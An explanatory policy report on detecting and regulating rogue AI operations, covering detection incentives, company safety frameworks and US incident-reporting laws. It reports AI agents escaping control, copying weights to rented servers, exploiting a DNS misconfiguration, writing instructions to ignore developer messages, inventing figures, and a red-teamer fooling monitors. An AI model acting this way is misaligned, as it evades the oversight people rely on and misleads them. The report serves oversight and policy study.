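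In their economic model, ordinary fines discourage this kind of search because an investigation leaves documents behind, which makes a regulator more likely to learn of the problem. Suppose an AI developer has a security flaw that will do $10 million of harm to other people and would cost $5 million to fix. The regulator has a 50% chance of learning about the flaw if the developer has investigated, and a 20% chance if it hasn't. The regulator sets the fine at $20 million so that a developer that knows about the flaw bears the full cost of the harm on average. That developer would rather pay for the fix than face an expected fine of $10 million. But if it never investigates, its expected fine is only $4 million, which is less than the cost of the fix, so it does better by not investigating even if investigating is free.

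Pfaff and Sanchirico would raise the fine for companies that did not investigate. In this example, a fine of $50 million would be enough, because a 20% chance of paying it costs the developer $10 million on average, the same as the harm. The developer would then save no money by not looking. This is almost the reverse of a severity scale that penalizes late discovery, because a company that searches avoids the higher fine even if what it finds is old.

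A regulator often can't see how hard a company has looked for violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest relying instead on visible signs, such as how the violation came to light and whether the company disclosed it and took corrective action. An AI regulator could also check how long a developer keeps its logs and what share of its computing jobs it monitors. In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency offered to drop part of the fine if a company found a violation through systematic audits, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60, unless the violation had caused or might cause serious harm. For rogue AI operations, that exclusion would deny the reduction in the most dangerous cases, which are the ones a regulator most wants companies to find.

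Wei and Heim point out that a regulator may also avoid asking for incident reports if it thinks they will make it look bad. They describe how American aviation handled distrust between companies and regulators. Airline workers send voluntary safety reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish them. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railroad regulator set up a similar program through NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. AI companies compete fiercely and already keep many technical details secret, so they may behave more like the railroads.

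### Scoring the event and not the defender

A scale that records how long an unapproved system ran counts the same danger twice if it also adds a penalty for late detection. Suppose the same model starts the same unapproved copy of itself at two companies on the same day. One company lists all its running jobs every night and finds the copy the next morning. The other has no such list and finds its copy months later. The second copy was more dangerous because it ran longer, but its recorded running time already shows that. The added penalty would reflect the company's monitoring more than the system's behavior.

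A record can give the dates on which the operation started, was discovered and stopped, along with who discovered it. Readers can then calculate how long it went undetected and how long it took to stop after discovery. Stix and colleagues leave detection out of their scale, which makes sense because a system can be hard to stop whether or not anybody noticed it early.

A system's efforts to hide, however, are part of its behavior. METR grades concealment separately from overreach, by the steps an agent took to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence, so an investigator can grade an agent even if its attempts to hide failed within minutes. An agent that wiped its logs would get a high score for concealment, but an agent would not get one just because nobody was on duty to notice it.

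### Using detection in a plan

A company planning for events that haven't happened yet can safely make more use of detection. Manufacturers have done so for decades with failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers list the ways a product or process could fail, then rate each from 1 to 10 on how severe it would be, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it is to detect.

In the older version of the method, engineers multiplied the three ratings into a single risk number, which could give very different faults the same score. Quality Digest (2020) gives an example. One fault has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 8 and a detection rating of 3. The factory will catch nearly all the bad parts, but any that escape could kill a customer. Another fault has a severity of 3, an occurrence of 8 and a detection rating of 10. The factory will miss most of the bad parts, but they will only annoy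 people. Both score 240. The old method dealt with this by requiring attention to any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total.

The American and German car industries have since published a joint handbook that drops the multiplication. *White Paper FMEA* (2023), from the German industry's quality body, VDA QMC, lists the replacement of the old number with an "action priority" as one of the changes. The action priority comes from a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. A fault that is hard to detect is still more urgent, but that difficulty can no longer make an annoyance rank as high as a death.

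An AI developer could plan in the same way, by estimating how much damage each kind of rogue operation could do, how likely it is to start, and how soon staff would notice it. If staff would probably never notice, the developer should buy better monitoring, even though going unnoticed doesn't make an operation a worse kind of event. Developers will estimate more honestly if regulators don't use the estimates to set fines or compare companies, since either use gives developers a reason to overstate how good their monitoring is.

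METR found in its June 2026 progress report that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not hide a large one from investigators or survive a determined shutdown. The finding about hiding assumes that somebody is already investigating, so it gives little reassurance about a small deployment that nobody suspects. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

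Tests can replace some of the guesswork about detection. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and a monitor could read it, so METR judged that these models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. A change in how models reason could weaken that protection even if the monitors stayed the same.

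Repeated tests of this sort would also let a developer estimate how many operations it has missed. If its staff find eight of ten planted operations, they are catching about 80%, so if they also found four real ones that year, there were probably about five in all. The estimate will be too low if real rogue systems hide better than the planted ones, as the capable ones presumably would, but it is more informative than the count of four alone.

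### Detection from outside the company

Developers have reasons not to look for rogue operations, so it would help if outsiders could find them independently. Outsiders already find many human intruders. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, victims discovered the first evidence themselves 52% of the time and heard from an outside organization 34% of the time. In the remaining 14%, the attackers told them, usually to demand a ransom, but a rogue AI system trying to keep running would have no reason to announce itself.

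*Signals in the Noise* examines how much outsiders could see using open-source intelligence, which draws on public information, and cyber threat intelligence, which studies attackers and the traces they leave. Based on a literature review and interviews with 14 practitioners, it lists 12 kinds of trace and rates how feasible each is to collect and how useful it would be.

Transcripts of AI conversations that users post online rate highly on both counts. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) analyzed more than 183,000 of them for scheming, defined as an AI system's covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It found 698 credible scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, with the monthly number rising almost fivefold over that period. As with the hospitals, the monthly number could have risen partly because people were using more agents and posting more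 of what they saw.

This method works well for catching agents that mislead the people they work for, but poorly for catching an escaped copy on a rented server, which may have no user to post a transcript. Analysts can instead search public records of which domain names point to which machines, and public logs of websites' security certificates, for signs that a system is spreading. *Signals in the Noise* rates this kind of infrastructure evidence as highly useful but hard to get unless regulators give investigators access to private data.

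The practitioners had most confidence in watching traffic to the companies that run advanced models. A handful of cloud providers host most of the computing that such models need, so an agent that uses a model hosted by one of them has to keep sending requests there. A system that has taken its own weights and runs them itself doesn't have to send those requests, though it would still need chips. Legitimate customers also send enormous numbers of similar requests, but the provider can at least see who is paying for them, which an outside analyst usually can't.

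Ordinary programs also run around the clock at inhuman speed, and the paper rates such activity as having little value as a sign of AI because it is so easy to mimic. The practitioners consider it a better sign when a system does far more than a task requires or uses very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. Even then, an outsider would have trouble showing that no person was in charge, as Hugging Face did in July. The paper accepts that public sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. It recommends an international monitoring body funded from outside the AI industry, and agreements under which cloud companies would share data with it.

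Combining sources could help, because different people see different parts of the same event. Wei and Heim describe how the American aviation regulator learns about collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute, and by one estimate the regulator hears about 91% of collisions. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%. For rogue operations, reports might similarly come from cloud companies that notice an odd customer, banks that notice an odd account, and victims who notice an intruder.

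Outside reports would also give a regulator one of the signs that Pfaff and Sanchirico recommend. If a cloud company finds an operation that has run on a developer's stolen weights for six months, the regulator can ask why the developer didn't notice the theft. But an internal rogue operation may send nothing out of the developer's data center, leaving a cloud company or bank with nothing to report. Finding such an operation still depends on the developer's staff or on outside evaluators the developer has let in.

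## Rogue operation in company safety frameworks

When a developer's staff find an unapproved copy of a model, the company's rules largely determine what happens next. The most important rules are usually in its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks the company tracks and what it does when a model is close to posing them.

A company's safety framework can address rogue operation in four ways. It can treat rogue operation as an outcome to prevent for its own sake, or as a route to some other harm, usually one measured in deaths or financial losses. It can track whether a model can operate without permission and require stronger safeguards once it can, even if the model has never misbehaved. It can also commit the company to reporting rogue operation when it occurs.

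Companies in these different roles would respond differently to the invented case above in which a model escapes to a rented server for a month and does no harm. A company that wanted to prevent rogue operation for its own sake would consider the escape a disaster, while one that saw rogue operation only as a route to harm would consider it a near miss. A company that tracked only abilities would change nothing unless the escape showed that the model was more capable than anyone had thought. A company that had promised reports would have to report what happened.

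### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI maintains a threat model and sets measurable thresholds for each. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The safeguards are meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A month of unsanctioned operation on a rented server falls far short of this definition.

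OpenAI's framework lists autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability that METR began testing for in 2023, as one of its "research categories", which OpenAI studies without attaching thresholds or required safeguards. In the draft framework of December 2023, OpenAI tracked model autonomy, and a model reached the top level if it could escape the company's security or could support itself and replicate without much human help. Since the 2025 revision, a model could gain the ability to replicate without triggering any safeguard on that account.

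The thresholds can take effect before any damage occurs. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Good results on internal tests and expert opinion were enough, without any attack by Astra. Because the thresholds measure what a model can do, the break-in at Hugging Face did not itself cross one. Under this framework, an actual rogue operation matters mainly as evidence of ability.

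OpenAI (2026) published its newer and broader framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28 to explain how the company meets California's and the European Union's rules for advanced AI. It sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the older one, including contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident. It also makes loss of control a separate risk category, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation.

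OpenAI defines that category as risks "stemming from the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The words "stemming from" make the loss of control a source of later harm. But the definition also includes "evading the controls of a model developer or user" without requiring any damage. It then adds autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A copy of a model that paid for its server with honestly earned money would still be evading its developer's controls, even if it committed none of those crimes.

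A strict reader could therefore argue that an escape alone is already the kind of event the framework exists to prevent, because the definition of severe harm "includes" the 50 deaths and the $1 billion, which leaves room for other kinds. But the text doesn't require OpenAI to read it that way, and the company decides whether to accept a risk by considering the scale and probability of harm. A harmless escape would probably count as a serious warning about the model rather than a severe harm.

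To grade models for loss of control, OpenAI uses three tiers based on autonomy, the ability to deceive, and the potential for unauthorized action:

- At Tier 1, a model can reliably finish complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives only in narrow situations where someone has prompted it to.
- At Tier 2, it has roughly the impact of an expert on long tasks and can "reliably evade detection" across several kinds of test, even when monitors read its reasoning.
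- At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. One example of a Tier 3 ability is that it "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures".

That example describes an ability to sustain a rogue operation while people are trying to stop it. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. But OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. The commitment is also about deployment, so it does little about a copy that is already running.

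The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around oversight. The research model behind most of the July attack was never meant for release, so the framework applied to it only if it was one of those cases.

OpenAI has a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan for events that have already happened. Staff first decide whether an event qualifies as an incident and how severe it is. They then look for the cause, contain the problem, and check whether disclosure is legally required or otherwise advisable. The framework doesn't include the severity scale, so an outsider can't tell how severe OpenAI would consider the month on the rented server, but the company would at least have to investigate it.

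### OpenAI's changes since July

OpenAI's practice has changed faster than its two frameworks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

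In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole course of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

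This rule is much closer to a red line than anything in the two frameworks. Staff stop the work if they can't explain away the alarm, without first having to find a victim or predict a disaster. If the June alarm had concerned a critical boundary, the August rule would have required the on-call staff to have a better reason for letting the tests continue.

OpenAI next promised a disclosure framework because of an incident that had done no clear harm. Its agents had written about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company had treated this as a research finding about misalignment, whereas it had handled the attack on Hugging Face as a security breach. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks. The company acknowledged that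 it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behavior.

OpenAI published its standards on September 16 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, particularly ones that involve other organizations, take longer.

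One of the six reports concerns a model from the Astra family. When a task becomes too long for a model's context window, the model can write a summary and work from that. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which the model had written jailbreak-like instructions, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. In another case, a model searched public code for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.

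None of the six appears to be a rogue operation, because the models misbehaved while doing work that people had given them. Fried and Sabin report that the process favors disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain, so a harmless rogue operation would be an obvious candidate for disclosure. However, OpenAI's promise to disclose is voluntary, security and legal obligations can delay the details, and OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on.

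A smaller breach came soon after the new rules. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the monitors caught the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after 2.5 hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

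Detection took 15 minutes, which is better than July's nine days, though the two events are too different for a fair comparison. The containment lag was less impressive. If the August rule applied to that alert, staff should have explained it or paused the work within half an hour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, combines these practices into one account. It divides a model's life into three stages, and a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next:

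- In research, the model trains and runs in isolated environments without internet access. OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm.
- In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI relies more on alignment, automated filters and monitoring.
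- In external deployment, the public can use the model, and the company adds investigations of suspicious users.

An internal rogue deployment could begin in either of the first two stages, which the older frameworks barely cover. During research, according to 日本時事新聞, the system automatically stops the work if it detects that a model has reached the internet. A central "Control Room" can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it. The delay comes from a permissions cache, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. This cutoff works only on the company's own machines, so it would not affect a copy on a rented server.

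The November account also contains OpenAI's clearest commitment about harmless events. The company will investigate any safeguard failure, even if no harm resulted, and will tell the public where possible and appropriate. When employees disagree about whether to publish a case, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides. A month-long escape would therefore require an investigation, and probably a public report, even if the copy did only honest programming. The commitment leaves open how severe the company considers harmless rogue operations.

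OpenAI has also begun to hold models back because of how they behave. On September 28, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Reuters, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

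That reason differs from those in the *Preparedness Framework*, where dangerous abilities trigger safeguards. Here the problem was reportedly the model's tendency to go beyond what it was permitted to do, and nobody needed to show that this would lead to thousands of deaths. But shelving a release only keeps a model from customers. The company could still run it on its own systems, where it could do unapproved work with far better access.

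On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, but considers that an aspiration for now. The requirement would apply during training, when a model is not yet a product and most release rules don't apply.

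### Anthropic

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8. The first version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and required safeguards for each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Early signs of autonomous replication were among the triggers for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that trigger with a "checkpoint", which called for more testing but did not automatically require stronger safeguards.

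OpenAI and Anthropic both initially treated the ability to replicate as a trigger but later stopped. Their remaining triggers concern abilities that lead more directly to harm, such as building weapons, or that speed up AI research.

Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on February 24, changed the policy much more. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the industry from what the company does on its own, and it drops the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. The policy now relies heavily on periodic Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses how much catastrophic risk its models pose.

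The policy addresses rogue operation through these reports, which treat it as a pathway to later harm. METR reviewed the October 2025 pilot report by Bowman and colleagues and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low, though it disagreed with parts of the argument.

In April 2026, Anthropic updated the policy to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

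The most recent Risk Report, from August 2026, focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic identifies only as Model 2. It makes eight claims about misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. Anthropic also argues that the misalignment it knows about will do little harm, and that its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behavior.

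Anthropic's remaining claims cover the case where a model is misaligned anyway. The company thinks its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is pervasive and undiscovered. It assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and an escape to an outside server would presumably be harder to reverse than a rogue deployment inside the company.

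In this argument, an escaped model that runs harmlessly on a rented server for a month is not a catastrophe, but it could be strong evidence that a catastrophe is more likely than Anthropic had thought. The escape would show that the protections around the weights had failed. If nobody had noticed it, the claim about covert capabilities would also be hard to defend. But if monitors had caught the copy within an hour, the escape would offer some support for the claim that safeguards can prevent the worst outcomes.

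Anthropic uses two kinds of internal monitoring and control. Asynchronous monitoring reviews models' actions afterward, so it can shorten the detection lag but cannot stop the first harmful action. Blocking measures, such as sandboxes, code reviews and classifiers that block certain actions, can stop an action before it takes effect. The August report also includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment, which is useful for catching errors but hardly independent.

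Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with California's law. The framework covers the risks of sabotage and loss of control and describes how the company responds to safety incidents. Anthropic has also voluntarily disclosed harmless or nearly harmless cases, including the tests that mistakenly connected Claude models to the real internet.

On November 30, Anthropic went further than its policy required by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The essay that announced the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argues that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether developers will hold it back "when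 something looks wrong". Pausing general release reduces the number of places where a model runs, but it does not cover use inside the company, and an internal rogue deployment needs only one place to run.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind comes closest to making the loss of human control a trigger. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Most concern either misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. The framework also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment, based on what the company calls instrumental reasoning.

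A model reaches the first level of instrumental reasoning when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Situational awareness means the model can work out and use relevant facts about where it is running, and stealth means it can get around basic oversight. The company proposes having an automated system monitor the model's written reasoning. At the second level, that monitoring is no longer enough, and the company treats what to do next as a research question.

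Researchers at the company built five evaluations of stealth and 11 of situational awareness to test for these abilities. In 2025, none of the models they tested showed concerning levels of either. In 2026, METR found that agents inside Google and three other companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, which suggests that the 2025 results may not have stayed reassuring for long.

The phrase "undermining human control" does not mention deaths or money, so a model could trigger safeguards without anyone working out how it would hurt people. But the framework's stated purpose is to prevent severe harm, and its levels apply to a model's abilities before an event occurs. If a Google model ran on a rented server for a month, the company would have good reason to reconsider which level the model had reached, though the framework would not classify the month of operation itself as severe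 harm.

Google DeepMind's promise to share information also depends on a model's abilities. If a model reaches a critical level of ability and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform the appropriate government authorities. A weak model that escaped through a security mistake might not meet these conditions, even though outsiders would want to know about the mistake.

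### Meta, xAI and Amazon

The other large developers' frameworks vary more. Their 2025 versions, such as Google DeepMind's, are useful for comparison, but later revisions may have changed the wording.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes involving cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, then works backward to the abilities that could cause them. Meta would stop development if a model could uniquely enable one of the framework's threat scenarios and the company could not reduce the risk enough. The framework does not list rogue operation as a separate outcome, so it would matter only if the model were also moving toward one of the listed outcomes.

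xAI, which became part of SpaceX in 2026, did include loss of control in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It measured the risk mainly through honesty. One condition for deployment was that a model should lie in fewer than half of its answers on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Honesty is relevant, since a deceptive model is harder to supervise, but the test reveals very little about whether a model could copy itself or would keep running without permission. A model could also lie in 49% of the answers and pass.

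Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from February 2025, sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but has no separate threshold for rogue operation. The AI research threshold could still cover some models capable of rogue operation, because a system that can do AI research on its own probably has many of the skills it would need to maintain itself.

### How the frameworks treat detection

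These companies assess in advance how well a model could avoid detection. OpenAI puts a model in a higher tier if it can evade monitoring, Google DeepMind looks for stealth, and Anthropic asks how well a model could act covertly. A model with this ability calls for stronger precautions even if it has never hidden anything. None of these companies publishes a rule that treats a rogue operation as more severe because nobody noticed it.

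OpenAI's disclosure deadlines start once staff have sorted a case, so they don't penalize the company for finding an old one. This helps a company that searches its past records, and OpenAI has committed to looking for misalignment incidents without waiting for employees to report them. But a company that took six months to notice an escaped copy of its model could still meet a six-day target for disclosing it.

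The table compares how each framework would treat the model that ran on a rented server for a month and harmed nobody. The OpenAI and Anthropic rows include the companies' recent practices, which are stricter than the frameworks in some respects.

| Company and documents | An outcome to prevent in itself? | A route to other harm? | A capability that triggers safeguards? | An incident to report? | What would follow from the harmless month |
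|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | No | Yes, to mass casualties or very large economic damage | Not replication, which is a research category | No specific promise | Possibly a new assessment of the model's abilities |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Arguably, because evading controls needs no damage | Yes, to harms that include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | Yes, in exploratory tiers | Where the law requires it or OpenAI thinks it advisable | An internal investigation and a decision about reporting |
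| OpenAI, practices from August to November 2026 | In effect, for some security boundaries during training | Yes | Yes, and unauthorized behavior can also delay a release | Yes, voluntarily, even without harm | An investigation and probably a public report |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026) and Risk Report (August 2026) | No | Yes, to a later catastrophe | Not replication since 2024 | Through a separate compliance framework | New evidence about whether the company's safeguards work |
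| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | No | Yes, to severe harm | Yes, if a model could undermine human control | Only if a model's abilities pose a material risk to public safety | A likely reassessment of the model's level |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | No | Only if it leads to a listed cyber or weapons outcome | No | No specific promise | Nothing specific |
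| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | No | Yes, as part of loss of control | Indirectly, through a test of honesty | No specific promise for harmless cases | Nothing specific |
| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025) | No | Not separately | Indirectly, through automated AI research | No specific promise | Nothing specific |

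## American laws and bills

The companies' promises to disclose harmless cases are voluntary. State laws in California, New York and Illinois set most of what developers must report to American governments. All three require reports of "critical safety incidents" and share a definition of that term, which California adopted first.

### California's SB 53

According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026. The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

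The law is built around the idea of catastrophic risk. In the enacted text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

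- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Evading control is one of three routes to the harm, but the harm itself is deaths, injuries or lost property. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took two of those routes by carrying out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered and evading their developer's control. But they injured nobody and did limited financial damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same thresholds.

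A critical safety incident is an event that fits any one of four clauses:

- The weights clause covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, if it results in death or bodily injury.
- The catastrophe clause covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes.
- The loss-of-control clause covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The law does not define "loss of control".
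- The deception clause covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The model that copied itself to rented servers and ran there for a month on the proceeds of honest programming harmed nobody. It exfiltrated its weights, but the weights clause applies only if someone is hurt. The catastrophe clause also requires harm. Most people would call the month a loss of control, but the loss-of-control clause requires injury too.

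Whether the remaining clause, on deception, applies depends on how the model escaped. A model that disguised the transfer as a routine backup deceived its developer, but one that used an unmonitored connection arguably deceived no one. Even a deceptive escape counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. That would be easier to argue for a model that could attack a power grid than for one that could barely pay for its own servers. The developer is the first to judge whether an escape meets these conditions, and it has reasons to prefer the conclusion that no report is required.

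The thresholds also produce some odd results for events that do cause harm. Suppose a rogue operation steals $900 million from bank accounts. The sum is too small for the catastrophe clause, and the loss-of-control clause doesn't cover property loss. If the same model had instead driven a forklift out of control and broken a worker's finger, the developer would have to report it. Gluck's (2026) paraphrase of the loss-of-control clause in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* includes loss of property, but the enacted text doesn't.

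When an event qualifies, the developer must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the event poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators that September, lists what the report must contain: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Both deadlines start at discovery, so neither applies to a rogue operation the developer never discovers.

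### Other ways the state could learn of a harmless escape

Members of the public can report incidents too, so a cloud company that found the copy had run on its rented servers for a month could still notify the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's.

Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Their published frameworks must explain how they manage that risk, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". An internal rogue operation could therefore appear in a summary even if it didn't qualify as an incident. But Arnold and Llerena point out that if a law sets no minimum standard for risk assessments, a company can avoid awkward disclosures by assessing less.

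California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promised in its framework to report every rogue operation, harmless or not, failing to report one would break the law. This would give legal force to an endpoint that comes before any damage, but only for companies that choose it. It also gives cautious lawyers a reason to put such promises in a blog post instead of the framework. A company can remove a promise later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

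### Earlier drafts came closer

California's legislature considered a broader reporting rule in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" within 72 hours. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill's text, in which these incidents include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", the escape of a model's weights, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

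None of these events had to hurt anyone, and the model did not have to deceive its developer. But the incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. In the harmless month, the model's weights escape and it does many things nobody requested, so the only remaining question would be whether this increased the risk enough to count. Anthropic expected an escape by Claude Opus 4.6 to have limited stakes, and a developer that thought the same of its own model could have concluded that it had nothing to report.

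SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly, but that duty covered only copies "controlled by a developer", so it would not have applied to a copy on someone else's server.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored how people used them. He did not criticize its definition of an incident. Legislators narrowed the definition the next year, while working on SB 53. In the July 2025 draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed that month, the weights clause covered any unauthorized access or exfiltration, even if no one was injured. The deception clause did not require increased risk, and the loss-of-control clause counted financial and property damage as well as injuries.

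Under that draft, the developer would have had to report the harmless month because the weights had left. By September the legislature had narrowed all three clauses. The committee's September analysis lists reducing some categories "to those that actually result in harm" as one of the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill, two trade groups opposed it, and others wanted more amendments.

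New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as the legislature passed it in 2025, used almost the same list of incidents as SB 1047, including unrequested autonomous behavior. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), to count, an incident without critical harm had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

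The reference to evidence makes New York's draft slightly broader than SB 1047. Even if the escaped copy has already run out of money and shut down, its escape is evidence that the risk is higher than people had thought, because the next copy might keep running. A developer could still say that the incident had not increased the risk, since the copy that escaped no longer poses a danger.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). It adopts California's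 four clauses and drops the wording about behavior nobody requested.

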